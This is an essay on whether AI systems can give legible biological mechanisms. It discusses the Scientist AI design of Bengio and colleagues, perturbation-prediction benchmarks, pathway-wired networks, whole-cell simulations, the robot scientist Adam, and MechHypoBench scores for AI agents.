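The Predictor, which the 2025 paper calls the inference machine, takes a statement and its context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor might assign 0.05 to a statement about rain in Montreal. Ideally, this number is an average over all the theories, weighted by how believable each one is.

Suppose a biologist had asked the AI in 1991 whether the activator would put phosphates on a mutant ERK with no kinase activity. The kinase theory might give this a probability of 0.95 and the self-phosphorylation theory 0.05. If the AI weighted the theories equally, it would answer 0.5. The biologist would need to see the theories to tell whether 0.5 meant that two confident theories disagreed or that the AI knew nothing about ERK.

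The Explainer, a second trained component, is meant to provide something like this. It proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on the question and may arrange them in a chain or a graph. For the mutant ERK, it might propose "the activator is a kinase" and "ERK gains phosphates only through its own activity". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages its answers over several such sets. It can then return the statements along with the final number. When explaining why someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes.

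The Explainer's output is the part of the design most like what a biologist would call an explanation, and a biologist could object to one sentence in it while accepting the rest. But in the 2026 paper, the Explainer's main purpose is to save computation by picking out the few statements most worth averaging over. It doesn't have to produce a complete account, so the result could easily be a mechanism sketch with no symbol to mark where the gaps are. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the statements are also a faithful explanation, one that gives what the prediction actually depended on.

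### Can legible theories predict as well as a network?

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a system built this way could be much more interpretable than a single large neural network fitted directly to the data, and predict as well or better. They included fields where scientists have found no good theory and rely on machine learning.

The 2025 Scientist AI paper argues that the AI can break a theory into many simple mechanisms, each with a few variables and their direct causes. The resulting causal model is sparse, meaning it has few arrows. Some mechanisms may contain complicated numerical formulas, but a reader can still see which variables each formula connects. The paper also argues that a sparse causal model should hold up better in new situations, because changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, as Woodward's modularity condition requires. It supports the claim with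 arguments of this kind rather than a measured comparison. Measurements from biology are mixed and need a separate discussion.

The paper also allows a theory to include a black box as a last resort, in the form of a specialized learned predictor with all its parameters written out. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be rare because such theories are long, and the AI would prefer any shorter theory that explained the data equally well.

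How rarely the AI would need a large neural network as a last resort depends on how much data there is. A network with a million parameters of 8 bits each takes 8 million bits to describe, a penalty far too large for a study of 40 mice to overcome. But an observation that favours the network by 1.5 to 1 offsets about 0.58 bits, so about 14 million independent observations of that strength would cancel the penalty. Some kinds of biological data come in such quantities. The prediction of how proteins fold, the best-known success of AI in science that the 2025 paper cites, came from a large neural network rather than a short theory. So in the parts of biology with the most data, the last resort may be common unless the AI finds good short theories.

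The step from theories to answers is mostly illegible, even when every theory is legible. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor's quick answer to a particular question will generally remain uninterpretable, though it will often be more precise than one reasoned out from the leading explanations. They compare the Predictor to a physicist who knows what causes water to flow but judges by intuition how a particular stream will behave, and may be unable to put that judgement into words. They want users to be able to ask for progressively more detail about any part of an explanation. A biologist could inspect the theories this way and still be unable to check the arithmetic that produced 0.05 from them. If the mechanism were small enough, she could simulate it herself and compare the results.

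### Short theories and long histories

A preference for short theories seems natural in physics, where a few lines of mathematics describe many phenomena. Bengio and colleagues give the laws of physics and the rules of Go, which fit on a page, as examples of compact world models. They expect an AI to need little real-world data to learn its theories, because the amount depends on how long the leading theories are.

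Biological mechanisms are often long lists of parts that evolution happened to put together. If Beatty is right that evolution could have produced different mechanisms, nobody can derive the list from a short principle, and the AI has to learn it item by item. An AI that penalized long theories might therefore do badly at biology.

Suppose an AI has a theory of how a bacterium controls a gene and could add another regulator to it. *E. coli* has a little over 4,000 genes, so specifying the regulator's gene takes about 12 bits. Stating where the regulator binds, whether it raises or lowers output, and under what conditions might take another 8. The longer theory then starts with a prior probability 2²⁰, or about a million, times lower.

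Now suppose that each new observation is 1.5 times as probable if the regulator exists. One such observation is weak evidence, but 40 independent ones together favor the regulator by a factor of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. That is 23.4 bits of evidence against a penalty of 20 bits, so the theory with the regulator is now about ten times as probable as the theory without it. It became the more probable of the two at the 35th observation.

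The same calculation applies to each further regulator. A theory with fifty of them takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a theory with none, but it can still end up more probable if the data support each one. The prior therefore allows long mechanisms but requires evidence for every part. A single theory can also cover many species with few extra bits. Mice and humans inherited MEK and ERK from a common ancestor, so the AI can describe the cascade once and then list the differences.

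The observations have to be independent. Forty cells from one flask share any problem with the flask, so counting them as forty separate pieces of evidence would add a nonexistent regulator to the theory.

A harder case is a false theory that is shorter than the true one and makes the same predictions about everything in the data, such as an account of the operon in which lactose switches on the genes without any repressor. If leaving out the repressor saves 20 bits, the AI will assign the false account about a million times the probability of the true one. Repeating the four sugar conditions will never change that, because both accounts predict the same results. Testing mutants without a repressor would change it quickly. If the true account gives a probability of 0.999 that they make the enzymes without lactose, and the false one gives 0.001, each independent mutant that does so supplies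 about 10 bits, and three are more than enough. Evolution doesn't select mechanisms for having short descriptions, so biologists should expect such cases often.

Averaging over theories gives some protection against undiscovered missing parts. Each 20-bit addition to a theory starts out a million times less probable than the theory without it, but there are about a million possible additions of that length. If most of them were meaningful, and existing data didn't count against them, their combined probability would be about the same as the short theory's. A Predictor that averaged properly could therefore be fairly confident that *some* regulator was missing while assigning almost no probability to any one candidate. A system that reported only its best theory would lose this information.

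All these lengths depend on the language. "Repressor" is one word in English, but it would take a long definition in a language that described only atoms. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the choice of language is an important question but doesn't answer it. Natural language gives biology an advantage, since biologists have already coined short names for most of what they have found. It also makes a theory longer if it introduces a new kind of part, because the AI must define the part before using it.

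### Why the theories would be biological

Bengio and colleagues argue that limited computing power would prevent an AI from explaining a cell with quantum physics. A preference for shorter theories might otherwise lead it to do so, because the equations of quantum physics are far shorter than any textbook of cell biology.

To weigh a theory, the AI must estimate how probable the theory made the data, and the estimate comes from the Predictor itself. The equations of quantum physics determine what a molecule does, but working out the consequences for anything large takes an enormous amount of computation, so a Predictor with limited resources will do it badly. A detailed theory gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and a poor approximation will usually miss them, so the AI will underestimate how well the theory fits. For large systems, quantum physics therefore loses weight to chemical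 theories, which are less general but let the AI calculate an answer. For still larger systems, chemistry also requires too much computation, and the AI favors biological concepts.

This partly answers Franklin-Hall's complaint that mechanists have no principled reason to stop at receptors and ion channels when they could go on to atoms. An AI would stop at that level because it couldn't compute with atoms. The argument doesn't rule out her quarter-neurons, which take as little computation to reason about as ion channels. They would have to be ruled out by evidence that they fail to predict what drugs and mutations do.

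A true theory may also lose weight because its consequences are hard to compute. The ring of three repressors oscillates or settles depending on the exact steepness of repression, and a Predictor that handled such feedback poorly might favour a cruder mechanism whose consequences it could compute. The same pressure favours concepts that reduce the amount of computation a neural network needs. Many of these will be concepts that biologists already use, but Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee this, and a network might easily track hundreds of variables, far more than a person could keep in mind.

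### Which way the arrow points

A standard objection to learning causal models from data is that observation alone often can't determine which of two variables is the cause. Suppose nobody knew whether MEK activates ERK or the reverse, and a biologist measured both in many untreated cells. Both are active in 40 percent of the cells, neither is active in 40 percent, only MEK is active in 10 percent, and only ERK is active in 10 percent.

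The model MEK → ERK reproduces these figures if MEK is active in half the cells, and ERK is active in 80 percent of cells with active MEK and 20 percent of the others. The model ERK → MEK reproduces them with MEK and ERK swapped. The two models are equally long, and any observation of a cell has the same probability under both, so the AI would still consider them equally probable after observing a million cells.

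Adding variables only sometimes helps determine the direction of causation. In the chain RAF → MEK → ERK, once we know MEK's activity, also knowing RAF's doesn't help us predict ERK's. But the same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if MEK affects both RAF and ERK. The order of events can help, because the design doesn't allow a later event to cause an earlier one, but measurements of a fast pathway may be too far apart in time to show which change came first.

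Bengio and colleagues accept that the AI will be unable to tell some models apart. Their example is a mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds, where either could be written as the cause of the other. The ambiguity is harmless there because nobody could change one without changing the other. It matters for MEK and ERK, because a doctor who blocked the wrong one would be treating an effect instead of the cause.

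An intervention can distinguish the two models. If a drug switches off MEK and nothing else, MEK → ERK predicts that ERK will be active in 20 percent of the cells, while ERK → MEK predicts that it will stay at 50 percent. Suppose the biologist treats 40 cells and finds ERK active in 8. If the cells are independent, that result favours MEK → ERK by more than 2,000 to 1.

The AI's training data would include many results like this, because biologists have been blocking and deleting proteins for decades and publishing the measurements. So the objection is weaker for a system trained on the scientific record than for one trained on passive observations, though it still applies wherever nobody has done such experiments.

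Artificial data can't fill that gap. The 2026 paper requires the Predictor to answer questions about interventions, mainly so that it can forecast the effects of releasing its own answers, and suggests generating some of the training examples from sampled causal models. These examples could teach it how blocking MEK differs from finding MEK inactive. They couldn't reveal the true direction of the arrow, because each sampled model already specifies one. The paper's accuracy argument assumes that the growing dataset will eventually contain everything the observable variables can reveal about causal structure. If that doesn't settle the direction, an accurate Predictor should remain uncertain.

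The 2025 paper proposes choosing new experiments by information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The two theories of 1991, each with a weight of one half, leave 1 bit of uncertainty. Testing the activator on the mutant ERK would remove 0.71 bits on average, if phosphates had a probability of 0.95 under one theory and 0.05 under the other. Testing it again on normal ERK would remove none, because both theories predict phosphates.

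There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose informative ones, using imagined results. The system picks a candidate experiment, samples a relevant theory with probability proportional to its weight, and then samples an outcome that the theory makes likely. Repeating this many times teaches a second network to estimate information gain, and those estimates guide the first network. People would carry out or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the data. Bengio describes the model as a theoretical rather than an experimental scientist, and treats planning experiments as a later use of it.

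Information gain can only distinguish between theories that the AI has thought of. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, since the searcher never knows whether there is a higher peak somewhere they haven't visited. As a partial remedy, it proposes giving the AI all existing human theories as candidates. This would have covered ERK in 1991, when scientists were already discussing both explanations, but it wouldn't help with a mechanism that nobody had imagined.

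### What exists so far

Researchers have built small versions of one part of the design. Using a method called generative flow networks, they have trained neural networks to generate causal models with roughly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives them. According to the 2025 paper, the theories in this work were specific to one domain and short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI systems to write out. The method had not yet been shown to scale up. A theory of a cell's signalling network would be far longer than any of these.

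The 2026 paper defines the rest of the system and proves results about it, but doesn't report a trained Predictor. It lists what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it. Its accuracy guarantees hold in the limit of enough data and computing power, and depend on assumptions that Bengio and colleagues say should be tested on any real implementation.

One assumption is that the Predictor will interpret factual sentences as people intend them. Researchers could test this by checking whether it gives the same probability to paraphrases and translations of a claim, and whether it detects contradictions. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in what the unobserved variables mean. In biology, a variable labelled "ERK is active" might come to track the total amount of ERK, or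 whether authors tend to describe ERK as active, while every sentence in the explanation still reads normally.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses and estimate the risks of another AI's actions. They want to train the full Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit a language model's tendency to imitate people. The 2026 paper suggests that a version fine-tuned from a language model could still provide early evidence about whether the approach makes reasoning more accurate.

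## How much accuracy a legible mechanism costs

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system with legible theories could predict at least as well as a neural network fitted directly to the data. Cell biologists can check part of this claim, because they have measured what happens in cells after altering thousands of genes one at a time, and modellers compete to predict the results.

### Three ways to lose accuracy

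A legible mechanism can be less accurate than a black-box predictor because it leaves out numbers. The ring of three repressors settles when a = 3 and oscillates when a = 10, so a diagram with no value for a can't tell a reader which to expect. A modeller can recover this loss by measuring a, and the diagram stays as readable as before. (MechHypoBench is an attempt to measure the size of this loss.)

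A mechanism can also leave out variables. Suppose five genes each account for 4 percent of the variation in how fast a cell grows, and 200 others each account for 0.4 percent. A mechanism with only the five large ones would be easy to read and might have every arrow right, but it would explain just 20 percent of the variation. Adding the other 200 would account for the rest but make the diagram too complex for anyone to understand.

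Accuracy also suffers if a theory can use only concepts that people already have, because a network may predict well by tracking a quantity that no biologist has named. Even a small model can do this. One of the best predictors of the effects of altered genes describes each gene with ten numbers, none of which has a name.

Published comparisons usually vary several of these at once, so a gap in scores rarely shows which omission caused it.

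### Predicting the effect of altering a gene

In a typical experiment, biologists use a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene, then measure how much RNA the cell makes from each of its genes. Models have to predict these RNA levels after changes to genes, or pairs of genes, that aren't in their training data. Some are foundation models, large neural networks that developers first train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to the task.

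Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with baselines that they made deliberately simple. Their first test used 124 pairs of genes that biologists had switched on together in leukaemia cells. The models could learn from all the single genes and from half of the pairs, and had to predict the other 62. One baseline assumes that the two genes act independently:

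change for A and B together = change for A alone + change for B alone

with each change on a logarithmic scale. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum. Anyone can follow the additive baseline, but it's an assumption about how effects combine, not a mechanism, and it works only if somebody has already measured each gene alone.

The additive model also fails by construction on the most interesting cases, in which the pair's joint effect differs from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions out of a possible 124,000, or about 4 percent. No deep model was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline gets some of them right by accident, because in most real interactions the joint effect is weaker than the sum. If A alone lowers a gene's output by 2 units and B alone lowers it by 1, the sum is −3, so the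 baseline's prediction of 0 implies a weaker joint effect.

For single genes that the models hadn't seen altered, one baseline always predicted the average of the training data. Another was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is a table of RNA levels, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each altered one, and b holds the average of each row. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each altered gene, and W, fitted to the data, combines the two. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. The same linear model beat everything else when P was taken from experiments on altered genes, usually in a different kind of cell. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep models.

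The deep networks' illegibility therefore brought no gain in accuracy in these tests. But this doesn't show that a mechanism would have been as accurate, because the ten numbers are a statistical summary and don't represent molecules. A biologist could repeat the arithmetic without learning how one gene affects another.

Models that look more like mechanisms have predicted poorly. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compares GEARS, one of the deep models that later predicted less accurately than the linear ones, with a baseline that infers which genes regulate which and passes each change along the resulting network. GEARS predicted better than the baseline. Kernfeld and colleagues, in a benchmark cited by *PerturBench* (2024), tested a range of methods built on gene regulatory networks and found that they seldom beat simple baselines.

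*The Delta Gap* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. Spreading a change along a graph of genes whose activity rises and falls together scored 0.103. Looking up the measured effects of apparently similar changes scored 0.211, and would have scored 0.592 if the lookup had always found the right matches. The graph's links are correlations, so it may be a poor substitute for a real mechanism. Still, a biologist who used the graph instead of the lookup would lose about half the score, and even the lookup scored far below what the data would allow.

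### The argument about metrics

Defenders of deep models blame the scoring. If switching off a gene changes 30 of 1,000 other genes by 1 unit each and leaves the rest unchanged, predicting no change gives a total squared error of 30. A model that gets those 30 exactly right but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 970 has an error of 38.8, so it scores worse than the uninformative prediction of no change.

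According to *Diversity by Design* (2025), this dilution of the signal leads models to predict nearly the same average response for every gene. The paper proposes giving more weight to the genes that matter biologically and calibrating each score against one baseline that should do badly and one that should do well. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* applies calibration to the whole dispute and concludes that the earlier verdicts were largely due to the metrics.

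The choice of metric can't fully explain these results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated their test on pairs with several other measures, including some restricted to the genes that changed most, and got the same overall result. A model can also score well by predicting the same general stress response every time, if most altered cells share one. The evaluation framework *Systema* is designed to discount such shared variation, and in its tests on ten datasets, simple averages performed about as well as three established models. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open and advises choosing a metric to suit the intended use. In a talk, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) suggested predicting outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. These outcomes are also closer to the phenomena that biologists write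 mechanisms to explain.

Newer models have reopened the question of whether large models outperform simple methods, but have not settled it. Google DeepMind released one trained on more than 564 million cell states, and its announcement, Google's *CellGemma*, claims that it was the only model in the study to beat the population average in all 32 evaluations. A Russian news report, *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026), adds that it recovered about 49 percent of the recoverable signal, against 33 percent for the average. These are the developer's own results. By contrast, *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method, COMPASS, that outperforms GEARS and two foundation models on unseen cell lines. COMPASS splits each effect into a part specific to the cell line and a part shared by all cell lines.

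The same paper describes a benchmark that is more relevant to finding mechanisms. It reverses the task by giving a model the changed cell and having it identify the altered gene. Models designed to predict effects, including GEARS, performed close to chance in unfamiliar cell lines. A model can therefore predict an intervention's effects fairly well and still be nearly useless for identifying the cause of a change.

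### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, runs a yearly contest on data it has not yet released, so no developer can choose a favourable test. In 2025 the task was to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when biologists turn down single genes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models had a larger average error per gene than the baseline. The leading teams concentrated on the other two scores, which measure how well a model tells alterations apart and identifies the genes that respond. The winning entry combined a neural network with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* reports that the company's own regression model also did very well.

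The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams saw only unaltered cells from each test cell line and had to predict what turning down particular genes would do to them. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the final results. Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, won with 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira's team scored 0.3263. These scores combine six measures and aren't percentages of correct answers. They also don't measure progress since 2025, because both the task and the scoring changed.

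The top five teams all started from experiments in other cells and adjusted the results for the new cells. Screens in two other cell lines had already covered 298 of the 300 genes. Even Xaira, which has a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with existing measurements.

DeepTech reports that Arc's own analysis found the models miss much of how responses differ between kinds of cell. For the same gene, the ten best models on the validation data predicted responses in different cell lines with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55. They also predicted too many effects. Turning down one gene typically changed 22 to 44 others significantly, but the median prediction from Illumina's model was about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models don't yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

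A mechanism ought to help with this, because it can explain why an intervention that works in one cell fails in another, for instance if the second cell doesn't make one of the proteins involved. None of the methods that DeepTech describes uses a mechanism this way. The FlowState team split its prediction into modules for the direction of each change, its size, and its spread among individual cells. Sina Khodaveisi, a member of the team, said that this makes it easier to understand how the model reaches a result. The modules make the computation more legible, but they don't explain the biology behind the result.

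Some of the shortfall may come from incomplete data. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds models of cell signalling, reports that many current technologies capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, which limits what any kind of model can learn.

### Recovering the network itself

Other contests score the causal graph directly. In the HPN-DREAM challenge of 2013, teams received measurements of about 45 proteins in four breast cancer cell lines, each exposed to eight different stimuli, with and without drugs that block particular kinases. They submitted a causal graph for each of the 32 combinations of cell line and stimulus. Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring causal molecular networks*, tested the graphs against data the teams hadn't seen, from cells given a drug that blocks the kinase mTOR. In a good graph, the proteins downstream of mTOR should be the ones that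 changed under the drug.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of 74 teams averaged 0.78. A graph built by pooling the participants' background knowledge, without the contest's data, did about as well. This is encouraging for legible output, since concepts biologists already had were enough to match the best algorithm. But the test was easy in one respect, because it covered only whether a protein lay downstream of mTOR. A graph could score well even if it showed the wrong route and left out the size of the effect. The score of 0.78 therefore can't be compared with a correlation of 0.21 in predicting RNA levels.

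CausalBench uses single-cell data and covers far more genes. Chevalley and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, used more than 200,000 altered cells from two human cell lines. Nobody knows the true graph, so for each arrow from gene A to gene B that a method proposes, they measured how far B's activity shifts when biologists turn down A. They also estimated how many real effects each graph leaves out. A cautious method does well on the first measure but leaves out many real effects.

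Established methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them. This was surprising because interventions should show the direction of a causal link, and they do improve results on artificial data. Many of the methods couldn't scale to so many genes and had to be applied to parts of the problem.

A public contest then produced better methods. One of the strongest, Mean Difference, ranks each pair of genes, A and B, by how much B's average activity changes when A is turned down. This is close to the benchmark's own definition of success, but it is a poor guide to mechanism because it would draw an arrow from the first gene in a chain to every gene further along. The graph RAF → MEK → ERK is more informative without an arrow from RAF to ERK, but adding that arrow would improve the score on CausalBench's first measure. High scores on this benchmark are therefore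 much stronger evidence that a method can find effects than that it has found the steps in between.

### Neural networks with biological labels

In 2018 Jianzhu Ma, Trey Ideker and colleagues described DCell, a neural network designed to avoid the choice between accuracy and legibility. Its units correspond to 2,526 parts and processes of a yeast cell. Each gene connects only to the units for the parts and processes it belongs to, and these feed into units for larger parts, up to the whole cell. After training on several million combinations of deleted genes, DCell predicted growth about as well as a neural network without these biological restrictions.

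Haitham Elmarakeby and colleagues applied the same idea to cancer in 2021. Their network, P-NET, has connections based on the biological pathways in the Reactome database, and it distinguishes primary prostate tumours from advanced, treatment-resistant ones. On data from 1,013 patients, it achieved an AUC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, and outperformed the conventional models they tried. It also highlighted the gene *MDM4*, and experiments on prostate cancer cells supported the gene's role in treatment resistance.

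If the labels describe what the units do, these networks are legible with almost no loss of accuracy. However, wiring a network by pathways also removes most of its connections, and a network with fewer connections often learns better from a thousand patients, whichever connections remain. Comparing it with a network that has the same number of connections, assigned at random, would show whether its accuracy comes from the pathways or from having fewer connections.

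In *Sparsity Is All You Need*, Caranzano and colleagues (2025) compared 15 pathway-based models with randomly wired versions. The random versions performed as well as the originals, and in three cases better. They could also still pick out genes with known links to the disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) had found a related problem in P-NET. When they retrained it from different random starting values, the units ranked as most important changed, and units with many connections tended to rank highly regardless of the data.

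These controls weaken the claim that biological labels make a model legible without reducing its accuracy. A pathway label restricts which genes feed into a unit, but the unit can combine them in whatever way predicts best. A unit labelled "DNA repair" might track how fast a tumour is growing. The labels don't reduce accuracy because they don't force units to represent the concepts they name. DCell and P-NET therefore don't show that a model confined to existing concepts predicts as well as one that isn't.

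### Whole-cell models

At the other extreme, every part of a whole-cell simulation represents the biological process or quantity it is named after. Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first such simulation in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. Their simulation combines 28 smaller models, each for one process such as copying DNA or making proteins. The smaller models run separately for one simulated second, then update their shared molecule counts before running for another. The whole simulation has more than 1,900 parameters, which the team took from over 900 publications.

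Karr and colleagues simulated the loss of one gene at a time, and their model was correct in 79 percent of cases about whether the bacterium would survive. Earlier experiments had classed 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes as essential, so always predicting death would be correct for about 79 percent of those. The two sets of genes aren't identical, but the model can't be much more accurate than that trivial guess.

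The model's advantage is that researchers can trace some of its errors to specific assumptions, which they could not do with a black-box predictor that had the same error rate. Sanghvi and colleagues (2013) compared simulated growth rates of mutants with measured ones and traced some of the disagreements to the assumed speeds of particular enzymes. They predicted what the speeds should be, and laboratory measurements confirmed their predictions.

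Later models are much larger. Macklin and colleagues (2020) built one of *E. coli* that has more than 19,000 parameters and covers 43 percent of the well-understood genes. They used it to check published measurements against one another and found, for example, that the reported output of ribosomes and RNA polymerases was too low to sustain observed growth rates. *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D* (Thornburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a bacterium whose genome researchers had cut to 493 genes. The model tracks molecules through space over a full cell cycle of about 100 minutes. It reproduces the measured doubling time, RNA lifetimes and number of ribosomes, although imaging data helped set how the simulated cell grows.

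No neural network has competed on these tasks, so we can't tell from these models how much accuracy is lost by making a mechanism legible. Adding numbers and variables repairs the first two kinds of loss, but it makes a model harder to read. A reader who spent one minute on each of the *E. coli* model's 19,000 parameters would need about 40 eight-hour days. As with a large set of Kappa rules, she would then have to run the simulation to find out what the parameters do together.

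### Where the cost is high

A short, readable theory loses little accuracy when many small influences combine into a few quantities, as in the growth law of Scott and colleagues.

By contrast, a biologist who accepted only legible predictions of protein shape would lose most of what the field has gained. A protein's shape depends on weak attractions among hundreds of amino acids, and changing a single amino acid may matter a great deal or not at all. In the 2020 round of a long-running prediction contest, the neural network AlphaFold 2 placed a typical protein's backbone to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. No known theory that a person could work through by hand comes close to either figure.

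AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, while a folding mechanism would describe how the chain reaches it. A biologist who wants to know how allolactose releases the repressor from the operator can take the repressor's predicted shape as an input and still write every later step as a mechanism. Only the claim about the repressor's shape then depends on an illegible prediction, and she can check it separately by determining the structure in the laboratory.

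## How well current AI systems propose mechanisms

A legible mechanism is useful only if it is correct. Computers were proposing explanations in biology long before language models could, and one of the earliest cases is still among the most thoroughly checked.

### Adam, the robot scientist

In the 2000s Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them itself. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain reactions and so must have enzymes for them, but they didn't know which genes code for those enzymes. Adam's task was to find those genes. It stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, as King describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). It chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

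A typical hypothesis was that the gene YER152C codes for an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. Adam found candidate genes by looking for yeast genes that resemble the gene for the same enzyme in other species. If the hypothesis was right, yeast without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain compounds in its food. Adam grew both kinds with and without those compounds and compared their growth rates.

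King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) adds that the team used logic to record the work in great detail, so that others could trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it.

Growth is indirect evidence, because losing a gene can slow a cell's growth for many reasons. The team therefore tested some of the conclusions by hand. They purified the proteins made from three genes that Adam had linked to the lysine enzyme, and all three catalysed the expected reaction. They also searched the literature and found that other biologists had already published strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. This was a good sign that the method worked, though it meant the six weren't new discoveries. Adam had treated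 them as open questions because its database was incomplete.

Adam's hypotheses were easy to check because each one filled a single gap in a pathway that biologists had already drawn. A language model can propose almost any mechanism in ordinary prose, but someone then has to judge whether the proposal is correct, and two correct accounts may use different words.

### Scoring a mechanism by what a reader can predict

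Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, evaluate a proposed mechanism by giving it to a reader who has seen nothing else and counting how many correct predictions the reader can make from it, rather than by comparing wording. Their benchmark, MechHypoBench, contains 300 tasks based on 244 papers from 14 scientific fields and 150 real datasets.

To build a task, the designers turned a mechanism claimed in a paper into a graph of processes, with some help from a language model. They added equations and numerical values so that the graph could produce data. Then they took a real dataset from an unrelated study and used its variables as the conditions under which the mechanism operates. They computed the mechanism's response to each set of conditions and added some noise. The resulting data are sampled unevenly, like real measurements, but the designers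 know exactly what produced the response. They also replaced the scientific names with neutral ones so that an AI couldn't just recall the paper.

The conditions have four parts. If the *lac* operon were one of the tasks, the factor under study might be lactose, and the context that modifies its effect might be glucose. The history might be whether the cells already contain permease, and the phase, or stage of the process, might be the first few minutes after someone adds lactose. The response would be the output of β-galactosidase.

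An AI agent analyses the visible part of the data and writes a mechanism in whatever form it likes. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only that text. It then considers pairs of conditions that differ in one respect and predicts whether the response will rise, fall or stay the same. Xie and colleagues don't let the agent answer these questions itself, because it might use patterns that it noticed in the data but left out of its explanation. (For the same reason, a reader of this kind can help to test whether an explanation is faithful.)

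A task counts as easy if the trends for each variable on its own predict the wrong direction in one to three out of ten comparisons. In a hard task, these trends are wrong in at least six out of ten, because the effect of one variable depends on the others.

| What the reader receives | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
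| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's mechanism | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched text | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No text | 16.7% | 16.8% |

With the full equations, the reader is wrong about 3 percent of the time, so its own mistakes explain little of what follows.

Removing the equations and numbers lowers scores by 9.2 points on easy tasks and 14.6 on hard ones. This is the best available measurement of what a parameterized model adds to a qualitative one. The loss makes sense, given cases like the incoherent feed-forward loop. A correct account in words still lets the reader predict about five out of six hard comparisons.

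The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex software, scores 22.7 points lower than the true account in words on easy tasks and 32.1 points lower on hard ones. The same reader receives both texts, so this gap mostly measures how far the agent was from finding the mechanism and writing it down. On hard tasks, the gap is more than twice the loss from leaving out the numbers. In these tasks, an AI loses some accuracy by having to give its theory in words, but much more by having the wrong theory.

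Mismatched text is a better baseline than no text because a reader given no text probably predicts "no change" most of the time, which is seldom right here. Any mechanism encourages the reader to pick a direction. The best agent scores 26.8 points above mismatched text on easy tasks but only 10.9 points above it on hard ones, which is about a quarter of the gap between mismatched text and the correct account in words.

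The agents do less well when judged by the probabilities the reader gives for each direction. On hard tasks, a reader with the best agent's mechanism gave the true direction a geometric mean probability of about 0.27, calculated from the average logarithm that Xie and colleagues report. Equal probabilities for the three answers would have given 0.33. When the reader had the correct mechanism described in words, the figure was 0.58. The agent's explanations must therefore have made the reader confident in a wrong answer fairly often, although part of the shortfall may come from missing answers, which Xie and colleagues score as if the agent had written nothing.

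The other general agents scored between 28 and 34 percent on the hard tasks, which is worse than mismatched text. Missing or invalid answers also affected these scores, numbering between 11 and 86 out of 300 depending on the agent. AI-Scientist-v2, which is designed for automated science, scored 59.2 percent on easy tasks and 43.8 percent on hard ones, below the general-purpose agent that also used GPT-5.6 Sol.

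To find out where the agents go wrong, Xie and colleagues gave two of them ready-made summaries of how the response varied across conditions. The summaries contained no new data, but both agents scored 10 points higher on a set of 40 tasks. Telling the agents to keep careful records of their own findings added only about 2 points. So the agents miss useful patterns in the data, and keeping records doesn't help them find those patterns. Even with the summaries, they still scored well below the correct account, so spotting the patterns is only part of the difficulty.

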